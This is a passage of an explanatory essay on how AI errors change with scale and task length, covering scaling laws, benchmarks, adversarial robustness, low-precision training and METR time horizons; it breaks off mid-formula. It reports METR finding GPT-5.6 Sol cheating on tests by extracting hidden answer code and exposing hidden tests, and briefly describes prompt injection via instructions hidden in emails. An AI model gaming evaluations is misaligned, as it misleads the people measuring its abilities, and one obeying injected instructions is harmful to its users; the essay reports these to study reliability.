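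That ratio has held up well. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the published parameter counts differed by up to 15.2 percent from those given by a standard formula, and that the ratio stayed near 20 with either set. The exponents are less secure. When Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately added or subtracted up to 40 million parameters from every model's count, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48.

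Predictions far beyond the measured range are even less reliable. The usual way to fit the formula is itself a heuristic. A program improves the constants step by step from many starting points and keeps the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, replaced it with a method that comes with a guarantee. It divides the possible constants into boxes, computes a lower limit on the fitting error in each box, and discards the boxes that cannot contain the best fit. William Cook's team used the same principle to prove that its tour of Korean bars was the shortest.

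On four published sets of training runs, the usual curve-fitting method left an error 2 to 180 percent above the minimum. Other constants fitted the same data at least as well but gave very different forecasts. At 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data, estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Better fitting doesn't always help, since in an artificial example two fits with errors within 1 percent of the minimum gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 75. Loss falls in all these curves, but at different rates.

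### A benchmark that models outgrew

Low scores on a hard test can rise quickly. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 percent of it. By January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of 48 problems, or 31 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. In June, Claude Fable 5 reached 88 percent on a corrected version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

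Epoch corrected the problems between the first and last scores, so the two are not strictly comparable, and some early failures may have been faults in the test. But the rise is far too large for corrections alone to explain, and size alone cannot explain most of it either. Newer systems also differ in their data, their reinforcement learning and how long they reason before answering, and their developers seldom publish parameter counts. Errors fell from one generation of systems to the next, but we can't tell from these scores how much of the fall came from size.

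Epoch has since moved to problems that nobody had solved. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, by Burnham, describes the new test, which consists of 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget, in a language that lets a computer check the proof. Error rates depend on the questions, and people ask harder ones as systems improve.

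### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Average loss can fall while performance on a particular task declines, as long as the gains elsewhere are larger. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a 2022 contest, was a search for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Its eleven winning tasks showed this pattern in models with up to 280 billion parameters.

Wei, Kim and Tay (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then tested Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used five times as much training computation as the largest model in the contest. Performance still got steadily worse with size on only four of the tasks. On six, it fell at first and then recovered, and on one it improved throughout.

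Wei and colleagues suggest that performance on these tasks can fall before it improves because the tasks contain a distractor, an easier task that resembles the intended one. Suppose the task is to pick which of two animals is not a mammal. A small model can't identify the mammal, so it is right about half the time. A medium-sized model can identify the mammal but doesn't process the "not", so it picks the wrong animal and does worse than chance. A larger model processes the "not" as well and answers correctly.

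Prompt injection may be an exception. An attacker hides an instruction in text that the model is only supposed to process, such as an email it has to summarise. On the contest's version of this task, performance improved with model size up to a point and then declined. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the contest's report, describes this as the kind of task on which performance is most likely to keep getting worse. This may be because larger models are better at following instructions, including the hidden ones.

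Performance can also change within a single training run. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) examines whether it declines, using ten of the contest's tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The paper points out that a decline during training would be harder to anticipate than one between models of different sizes, because developers may already have tested the model on the task and found that it did well.

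### Resistance to attacks

Larger models are not reliably harder to fool. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters to classify text, for example as spam or not spam. They then attacked the models by adding a few tokens to the end of each text. In the strongest attacks, they searched for tokens that would push the model towards the wrong answer. They counted only texts that a model had classified correctly before the attack, so a weaker model's ordinary errors did not make it look more fragile.

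On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model, but less than 20 percent of the time against a model with 12 billion parameters. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about one-fiftieth the size. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, model size made no clear difference.

The results were more regular among Qwen2.5 models trained to refuse harmful requests, where every increase in size made the attack less successful. Howe and colleagues also trained their classifiers on examples of the attacks. Larger models learned more from each example, though they needed more computation to become as robust as smaller ones. When attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attacker gained at every size tested, but gained less as models grew. If that trend continued, defence would eventually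 take less computation than attack, though the largest models in the study were small by the standards of 2026.

Reward models have a similar weakness, which matters because developers use their scores to train other models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three reward models from the same family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool. One attack, which inserts sentences into a text, worked better as the models got larger.

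### Approximations that come with size

A model with hundreds of billions of parameters doesn't fit on one chip, and training it can occupy thousands of chips for months. Developers therefore have reasons to use approximations that a small model wouldn't need.

One approximation reduces communication between chips. In ordinary training, each group of chips computes a gradient from its share of the batch, and the groups average their gradients before every step. Apart from rounding, this gives the same result as a single enormous chip would. DiLoCo instead lets each group take many steps on its own before the groups combine their changes. After the first step, the groups are computing gradients for slightly different models, so the result only approximates ordinary training. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports that DiLoCo cut communication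 more than a hundredfold and still reached a lower loss than ordinary training in the case it tested.

Lower-precision arithmetic has a more mixed record. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) finds almost identical loss curves for 8-bit and 16-bit training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model over 160 billion tokens. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open model with 8 billion parameters whose developers switched to 8-bit arithmetic after about 8 trillion tokens. The switch made training 26 percent faster and at first raised the loss by only 0.01, but after another 300 billion tokens the loss rose much further, and they switched back.

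Newer chips can also multiply 4-bit numbers. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), *Full-Stack FP4* (2026), *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) and *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group, 2026) each compare 4-bit training with a more precise run.

| Source | Parameters | Compared with | Extra loss from 4-bit training |
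|---|---|---|---|
| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion | 16-bit | 0.84% |
| *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* | 8 billion | 16-bit | 0.87% to 4.00%, depending on the method |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 8-bit | under 1% for most of the run, just over 1.5% at the end |
| Zhao and colleagues | 124 billion | 16-bit | 1.39% or 1.73%, depending on the method |

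The training methods and run lengths in the table differ too much to show whether the gap grows with model size. Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve to their own runs, and on that curve the gap shrinks as computation grows. However, NVIDIA's experience suggests that 4-bit training may be harder for larger models and longer runs, because its 12-billion-parameter model needed protective measures that smaller models on shorter runs may not need. Training failed when all the main layers used 4 bits, so the engineers kept about 16 percent of them at 16 bits. They also rounded gradients up or down at random, with the probabilities set so that the result was correct on average.

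Zhao and colleagues explain why ordinary rounding can harm a deep network. Before scaling, a number in the common 4-bit format has a magnitude of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. Values between 1.75 and 2.5 round to 2. If they are spread evenly over that range, their average is 2.125, so rounding lowers them by 0.125 on average. This bias builds up over successive operations. If 100 multiplications each shrank a signal by 0.1 percent, the signal would lose almost 10 percent, while random errors of the same size would mostly cancel and leave a typical error of about 1 percent. A format with evenly spaced values avoids this bias, and it produced the smaller of the two gaps in the table.

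A loss gap of 1 percent is large by the standard of the scaling law. On Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates, doubling Chinchilla's training computation and dividing the increase evenly between parameters and data would lower its loss by about 0.9 percent, so a rounding penalty of 1 percent would cancel that gain. Benchmark scores often hardly change, however. NVIDIA's 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent on a harder version of MMLU, against 62.62 percent for the 8-bit one, although it was almost 3 points worse at programming. NVIDIA's chips do 4-bit arithmetic two to three times as fast as 8-bit, and whether the speed is worth the higher loss depends on details such as how much of the training time goes into these multiplications.

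Partial attention, in which the model skips most of the earlier tokens, has done little harm to performance in recent tests. In *MTraining* (2025), the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model stayed close to that of full attention on texts of 512,000 tokens. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), models trained on 3 trillion tokens did about as well with partial attention as with full attention. The version that used it from the start had the best results on many tests of maths and of finding facts in long texts. *SSA* (2025) finds that models trained with partial attention do better on texts longer than those they trained on. These averages can hide rare failures, as with DeepSeek's model.

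Reinforcement learning can add policy lag, which occurs when an outdated copy of the model writes the answers. According to *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most large-scale training still waits for the slowest answers in each batch, which leaves many chips idle, but several recent systems write answers and train at the same time. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) describes one such system that spreads the writing over distant machines and lets users set the maximum delay.

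How much out-of-date answers harm training depends on the length of the delay and on the correction used. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) finds that an 8-billion-parameter model learned more slowly in its first 400 steps when the trainer accepted older answers. Part of the delay arose while the model was still writing, and part while finished answers waited for the trainer. In *GAC* (2026), a model of the same size reached 53.8 percent with fresh answers. When answers were 16 updates out of date, existing corrections left it 4 to 5 points lower, but a new correction brought it to 53.7 percent. When answers were 32 updates out of date, training without a correction collapsed.

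### Fewer errors, but stranger ones?

As systems grow, they use more approximations, but their error rate on most tasks falls. This is possible because each approximation saves developers time, which lets them train a larger model or use more data, and this often reduces errors by more than the approximation adds.

Errors can become rarer while a larger share of them are strange. Suppose a small model makes 90 ordinary mistakes and 10 strange ones in 10,000 answers, while a larger model makes 9 ordinary mistakes and 5 strange ones. The total has fallen by 86 percent and strange mistakes have halved, but their share has risen from 10 to 36 percent. A user of the larger model sees far fewer errors but has a harder time predicting where the next one will occur.

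The experiments on attacks suggest that strange mistakes may be a growing share of real systems' errors, since size improved accuracy on ordinary inputs more reliably than resistance to deliberately unusual ones. The inverse-scaling tasks are evidence against a general rule, because several strange failures disappeared once models were large enough. None of these experiments measured what share of a model's everyday mistakes were strange, so the rising share is a reasonable guess, much less certain than the fall in total errors.

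## What happens to small errors when tasks get longer?

People give more reliable systems longer tasks, so a lower error rate per answer doesn't guarantee that fewer tasks fail. Many language models now work as agents, which choose each action after seeing the result of the last. A single mistake among hundreds of actions can spoil the outcome.

### How errors compound

Suppose an agent enters invoices into a company's accounts, and the accounts balance only if every entry is right. If it gets each entry right with probability p and never repairs a mistake, its chance of getting all t entries right is p^t. At 99 percent per entry, its chance of completing a batch of 100 without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent.

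The horizon is the length of task that a system completes at a chosen success rate s. Setting p^t equal to s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

| Success per step | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

Pessimists emphasise how quickly p^t shrinks. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made this argument in a 2023 talk, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (autoregressive models write one token at a time). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right doubles its horizon by reaching 99.5 percent, and doubles it again by reaching 99.75 percent. Each doubling requires half the accuracy gain of the one before. Scores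 on short questions can therefore seem to level off while the length of task a model can complete keeps growing exponentially.

The two sides agree on the arithmetic but differ on how hard it is to keep reducing errors. Raising per-step accuracy from 99.5 to 99.75 percent means eliminating half of the remaining errors, just as going from 90 to 95 percent does. If step errors fell at the same rate as the model-size term of the loss in Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, each halving would take almost eight times as many parameters. The formula for compounding errors also assumes that every step is equally risky and that agents never recover from a mistake.

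### Measuring horizons in human time

The best-known horizons come from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
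3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's success rate to the time people needed. The 50% horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50 percent.

A two-hour horizon means that an agent has about an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours, where that person is new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. The agent itself usually finishes these tasks several times faster.

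Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They reported that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about 110 minutes with OpenAI's o3. They attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

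Nobody knows how many steps such a task contains, so the compounding formula can't be applied directly. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed using minutes of human time instead. In his model, an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work, which statisticians call a constant hazard rate. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

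2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord's curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. He compared them by eye and called for a proper statistical test. If his model were right, the 99% horizon would be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. With the 50% horizon doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given task length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

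### Testing the constant-hazard model

Under the model, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, however good the agent is. Ord compared this ratio with METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and judged the difference to be within the margin of error. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a forum post, gives METR's figures for GPT-5. METR published the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, using its original set of tasks.

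| Model | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio (prediction: 0.32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 min | 59 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 25 min | 2 h 17 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 min | 4 h 49 min | 0.09 |

All three ratios are below the prediction, and the one for Opus 4.5 is less than a third of it. These agents fail more often on short tasks, or less often on long ones, than they would if their hazard rate were constant.

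One likely reason, which Ord mentioned in a footnote, is that some tasks are harder for an agent than others that take people the same time. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of the tasks and 10 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate falls to 80 percent at about 7 minutes and to 50 percent at about 44 minutes. The first time is about one-sixth of the second, even though the agent has a constant hazard rate on each kind of task. The overall rate drops quickly at first as the agent fails more of the hard tasks, then slowly because it still completes most of the easy ones.

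METR found that GPT-5's reliability varied between tasks of similar length. In six attempts at each task that takes an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all six attempts on only one task in 64.

The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relation between human time and difficulty. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily with human time outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore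 much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Self-correction also breaks the formula's assumptions. If the invoice agent makes a mistake in 1% of entries but finds and fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% remain wrong, and its 50% horizon rises from 69 entries to 693. Fixing the same share of mistakes throughout a task would not explain the low ratios, though, because the hazard rate would be lower but still constant. The ratio falls if agents get better at catching mistakes as a task goes on, or if the riskiest part, such as working out what the task requires, comes early.

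### A hazard rate that falls

Ord withdrew his proposal in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted another researcher's analysis of METR's data, which allowed the hazard rate to change during a task. With h as the 50% horizon again, the success rate is

0.5^((t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the constant-hazard model, and when k is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Every AI model in the analysis had a k significantly below 1, and most were close to 0.6. People had a k of about 0.37.

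| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the 50% horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the 50% horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

With a k of 0.6, the 80% horizon should be about 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is much closer to METR's figures. Newer models mainly had a lower hazard rate than older ones at every length, while k stayed about the same. Opus 4.5's low ratio would suggest a k of about 0.48, but its k in the analysis was similar to other models'. Ord finds this puzzling and suspects noise, since there is little data on any single model.

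The value for people may partly reflect differences between them. Even if each person's hazard rate were constant, the rate for a group of stronger and weaker people would fall over time, just as it does for a mixture of easy and hard tasks. People may also be better at recovering from earlier mistakes, and METR's data can't separate these explanations.

The new model predicts much shorter horizons at high reliability than a constant hazard rate does. For an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon, a constant hazard rate implies a 99% horizon of about 104 seconds, while a k of 0.6 implies about 6 seconds. Both estimates are uncertain. METR's own type of curve fits the data slightly better, and according to Ord, it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as the one from the model with k. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty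 tasks could distort the result.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An agent can fail a METR task because it lacks knowledge, chooses a bad plan, or makes a slip while carrying out a good one. Sinha and colleagues designed a test to isolate slips. They gave language models a list of five-letter English words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" stands for 12 and "chair" for −30, the correct totals are 12 and then −18. The model needs no outside knowledge, and it doesn't have to plan because each word determines the next step.

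The tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. At a steady 99 percent accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on, so errors accumulated at an increasing rate. The longer text might have made the models less accurate, or their earlier mistakes might have caused new ones. To find out, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

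Both explanations were right. Accuracy on turn 100 was lower than on the first turn even when all the earlier answers were correct, and it fell further as the share of errors in those answers increased. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong one.

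Larger models were more accurate in long conversations. When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100. But they were still vulnerable to self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors when the history contains its own earlier ones.

When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, earlier errors didn't lower their accuracy on turn 100, even if every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards models for correct answers rather than plausible continuations of the text, and the software removes earlier reasoning from the conversation, so the model works on each turn afresh. Deleting earlier turns also helped models that didn't reason, but asking them to check their answers only partly solved the problem.

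In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and looked for the longest list that each could add up in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could handle only about six words. GPT-5, with reasoning, handled 2,176. Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432, Grok 4 handled 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120. If each step carried the same risk of error, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 steps, and Claude Sonnet 4 about one in 1,900.

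These models date from 2025, and the test is much simpler than real work. A model can also add the numbers in any order or in groups, so 2,176 words may not require 2,176 sequential steps. But the researchers also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one in which agents shop on a simulated website.

The rising error rate is compatible with the falling one in METR's data because the steps in the running total are about equally hard, so a mix of easy and hard tasks can't hide the effect of earlier mistakes. Many of the newer agents in METR's data also reason before they act, which probably protects them from self-conditioning.

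### Do models repeat the same mistake?

You can't tell from a success rate whether a model fails the same way each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this by splitting a model's error into squared bias (the systematic part) and variance, as in the earlier comparison of simple rules with flexible methods. In that comparison, variance came from training on different samples of data, but here it comes from running one trained model repeatedly on the same question. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0 percent, when the model repeats one mistake, to 100 percent, when its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

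Suppose a programming task has one automatic test, and a model passes it in 70 percent of attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the mean squared distance from a perfect score is 0.30. The average score of 0.7 falls short by 0.3, so bias² is 0.09. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and error-incoherence is 0.21/0.30, or 70 percent.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues split the usual logarithmic loss in a similar way:

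average loss = KL(y ‖ f̄) + average of KL(f̄ ‖ f)

Here y puts all the probability on the right answer, f is the set of probabilities the model gives in one attempt, and f̄ is a kind of average of f over many attempts. The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. Other ways of splitting the error gave similar results.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. Sonnet 4, for example, gave a different answer almost every time it was asked about being disconnected.

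Error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions in all these settings. Hard questions might both take longer and produce less consistent answers, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that were longer than the median for that question had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although average accuracy was about the same. Differences between questions therefore can't be the only cause, but a model may still reason for longer because it is already unsure.

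Giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in all the models except Sonnet 4, perhaps because they had more room to notice and correct mistakes.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of general knowledge questions. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. On the hardest questions, bias shrank faster than variance. For example, if bias² fell from 0.4 to 0.1 while variance fell from 0.2 to 0.1, total error would fall by two-thirds, but error-incoherence would rise from 33 to 50 percent.

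The inconsistent share of error grew most clearly with size in small networks that the researchers trained to imitate a program searching for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to that point, but more of their remaining error was inconsistent. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. They also report a survey in which one group ranked AI models, animals, famous people and organisations by intelligence and another group ranked them by incoherence. Those ranked as more intelligent also tended to be ranked as more incoherent. These rankings are impressions, so they are much weaker evidence than the experiments.

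Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error because the model has improved. In the example with one automatic test, error-incoherence always equals the success rate, so it rises from 0 to 50 percent when a model goes from never passing to passing half the time. The multiple-choice measure doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the same tendency may account for some of the increase on hard questions. It affects the comparison of long and short attempts less because their average accuracy was similar.

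### Averaging and its limits

Inconsistent errors are easier to reduce than consistent ones. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged its probabilities over groups of up to 32 answers. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers in the group, while the bias stayed the same. If the programming example's scores could be averaged over four attempts, its variance would fall from 0.21 to about 0.05 and its error-incoherence from 70 to 37 percent.

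Averaging is less useful when a task involves many steps. Sinha and colleagues found that taking a majority vote among several attempts only slightly increased the number of words a model could add up. An agent that acts in the world often can't make several attempts, since it can't unsend an email or restore a deleted file without a backup. Its random errors can then build up over a task.

Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They acknowledge that they did not investigate why error-incoherence rises, and that their measure needs a known right answer, so it hardly covers open-ended work. They also believe that their tasks had well-chosen objectives. If developers train a model on a badly chosen objective, a more capable model may pursue it more consistently, and this kind of bias could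 account for most of the remaining error as other errors shrink. OpenAI's goblins are a mild example, because the reward itself favoured them.

### Cheating and the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR found a more serious systematic failure when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The model often exploited faults in the test or used forbidden methods instead of solving the task. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it submitted intermediate work containing code that revealed the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The wording of the instructions may have affected how often it cheated.

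The model's 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how one scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it thought GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

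Counting cheating as success rewards a model for fooling the test, but counting it as failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. The test score is a proxy for ability, and a model that cheats exploits flaws in that proxy, as KataGo's adversary exploited flaws in KataGo's evaluator.

### How far to trust the horizons

Even when models don't cheat, METR's tasks are now too short to measure the best ones reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

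The trend is more certain than the individual horizon estimates. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values lay within the old confidence intervals. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR's analysis treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. But accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

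METR has begun to supplement the time horizon with other tests. Before Claude Opus 5.5's release in September, METR (2026) evaluated it on five selected tasks, including a competition to train a small language model quickly. In November, METR published a broader update. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

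### Horizons in real work

METR's main tasks come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimates for research work inside the company.

| Human time for the task | Agents' success in March 2026 | Agents' success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures also test the constant-hazard model. Tasks in the second row are about twice as long, so the model predicts the square of the success rate in the first row, or 5 percent in March and 21 percent in October. The actual rates were much higher. With a k of 0.6, the predictions are 11 and 31 percent, close to OpenAI's estimates. The agreement is encouraging because k was estimated without these tasks, though two pairs of numbers are a small test.

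Length also matters less than a single horizon might suggest. In OpenAI's breakdown by type of work, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run trained models.

In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on slightly less than half of tasks of two to four hours. Those tasks are far shorter than the 11.3 hours that METR's strictest scoring gave GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of task that agents can complete in real work. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

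OpenAI's figures support the first claim, but the size of any widening depends on the curve. Going from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of the same length means the 50% horizon grew 1.9-fold in seven months if the hazard rate is constant, or 2.9-fold if k is 0.6. It would have grown 3.4-fold over the same period if it had doubled every four months, the rate Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart. OpenAI's researchers may also have given agents different tasks as the agents improved, which would affect the comparison in either direction.

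## What must a more general agent approximate?

Unlike METR's main tasks, many jobs require an agent to work out what the user wants. As a system handles a wider range of tasks, its designers can specify less in advance and it has to estimate more.

A chess program has to estimate very little. Its programmers give it the exact rules, so it can track the pieces and work out the result of any move. In principle it could play perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game and working backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. But a typical position offers about 35 moves, so looking ahead five moves by each side produces about 3 × 10^15 lines. Programs therefore skip many lines, stop the rest early and use an evaluator to estimate who is winning. Stopping early causes a well-known quirk. If a program's search shows that it will soon lose a bishop, it may give up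 a pawn just to delay the loss beyond the point where the search stops.

MuZero, the subject of *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), also has to learn what its moves do. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network turns the current observation, such as a picture of a Go board or an Atari screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
2. For each move under consideration, the model computes the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
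3. From each hidden state, it estimates which moves are promising and how well the game is going.
4. A search repeats steps 2 and 3 many times, and MuZero then chooses its move from the results.

Training adjusts the networks until these predictions match what happens in play. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble a board, and it can leave out anything that doesn't affect the predictions, such as the scenery in a video game.

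MuZero learns to approximate the effects of moves, which a chess program can compute exactly from the rules, yet it still played chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level. An additional approximation therefore doesn't have to make a system worse. However, games are unusually well suited to learning a model, because a program can play millions of them and each one ends with a clear result.

An agent that operates a computer has much more to estimate. Suppose a user asks it to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon next Friday. A screenshot shows only part of a web page, and the price on it may be out of date. A click may do nothing, or it may charge the user's card. The user may not want the cheapest flight if it leaves at 4 a.m. The agent must also decide whether to keep in memory the baggage rules it read 50 pages ago.

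| System | What it is given | What it must estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Exact rules, full view of the board | Value of positions |
| MuZero | Observations, available moves, rewards | Value of positions, effects of moves |
| Computer-using agent | A request, some tools, pictures of a screen | State of its surroundings, effects of actions, what the user wants, what to remember |

### AIXI, an agent with unlimited computation

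Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical agent that starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings but can compute without limit. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) describe it and build a practical version in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*. At each step the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. AIXI assumes only that some computer program generates these observations and rewards.

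1. It finds every program that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards it has received so far, given its actions.
2. It gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each additional bit halves the weight and simple explanations count for more.
3. It uses the weighted programs to predict what would follow each possible action.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward over the next m steps, assuming that it will also choose the best actions later.

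Numbering the coming steps from 1 to m, the formula is

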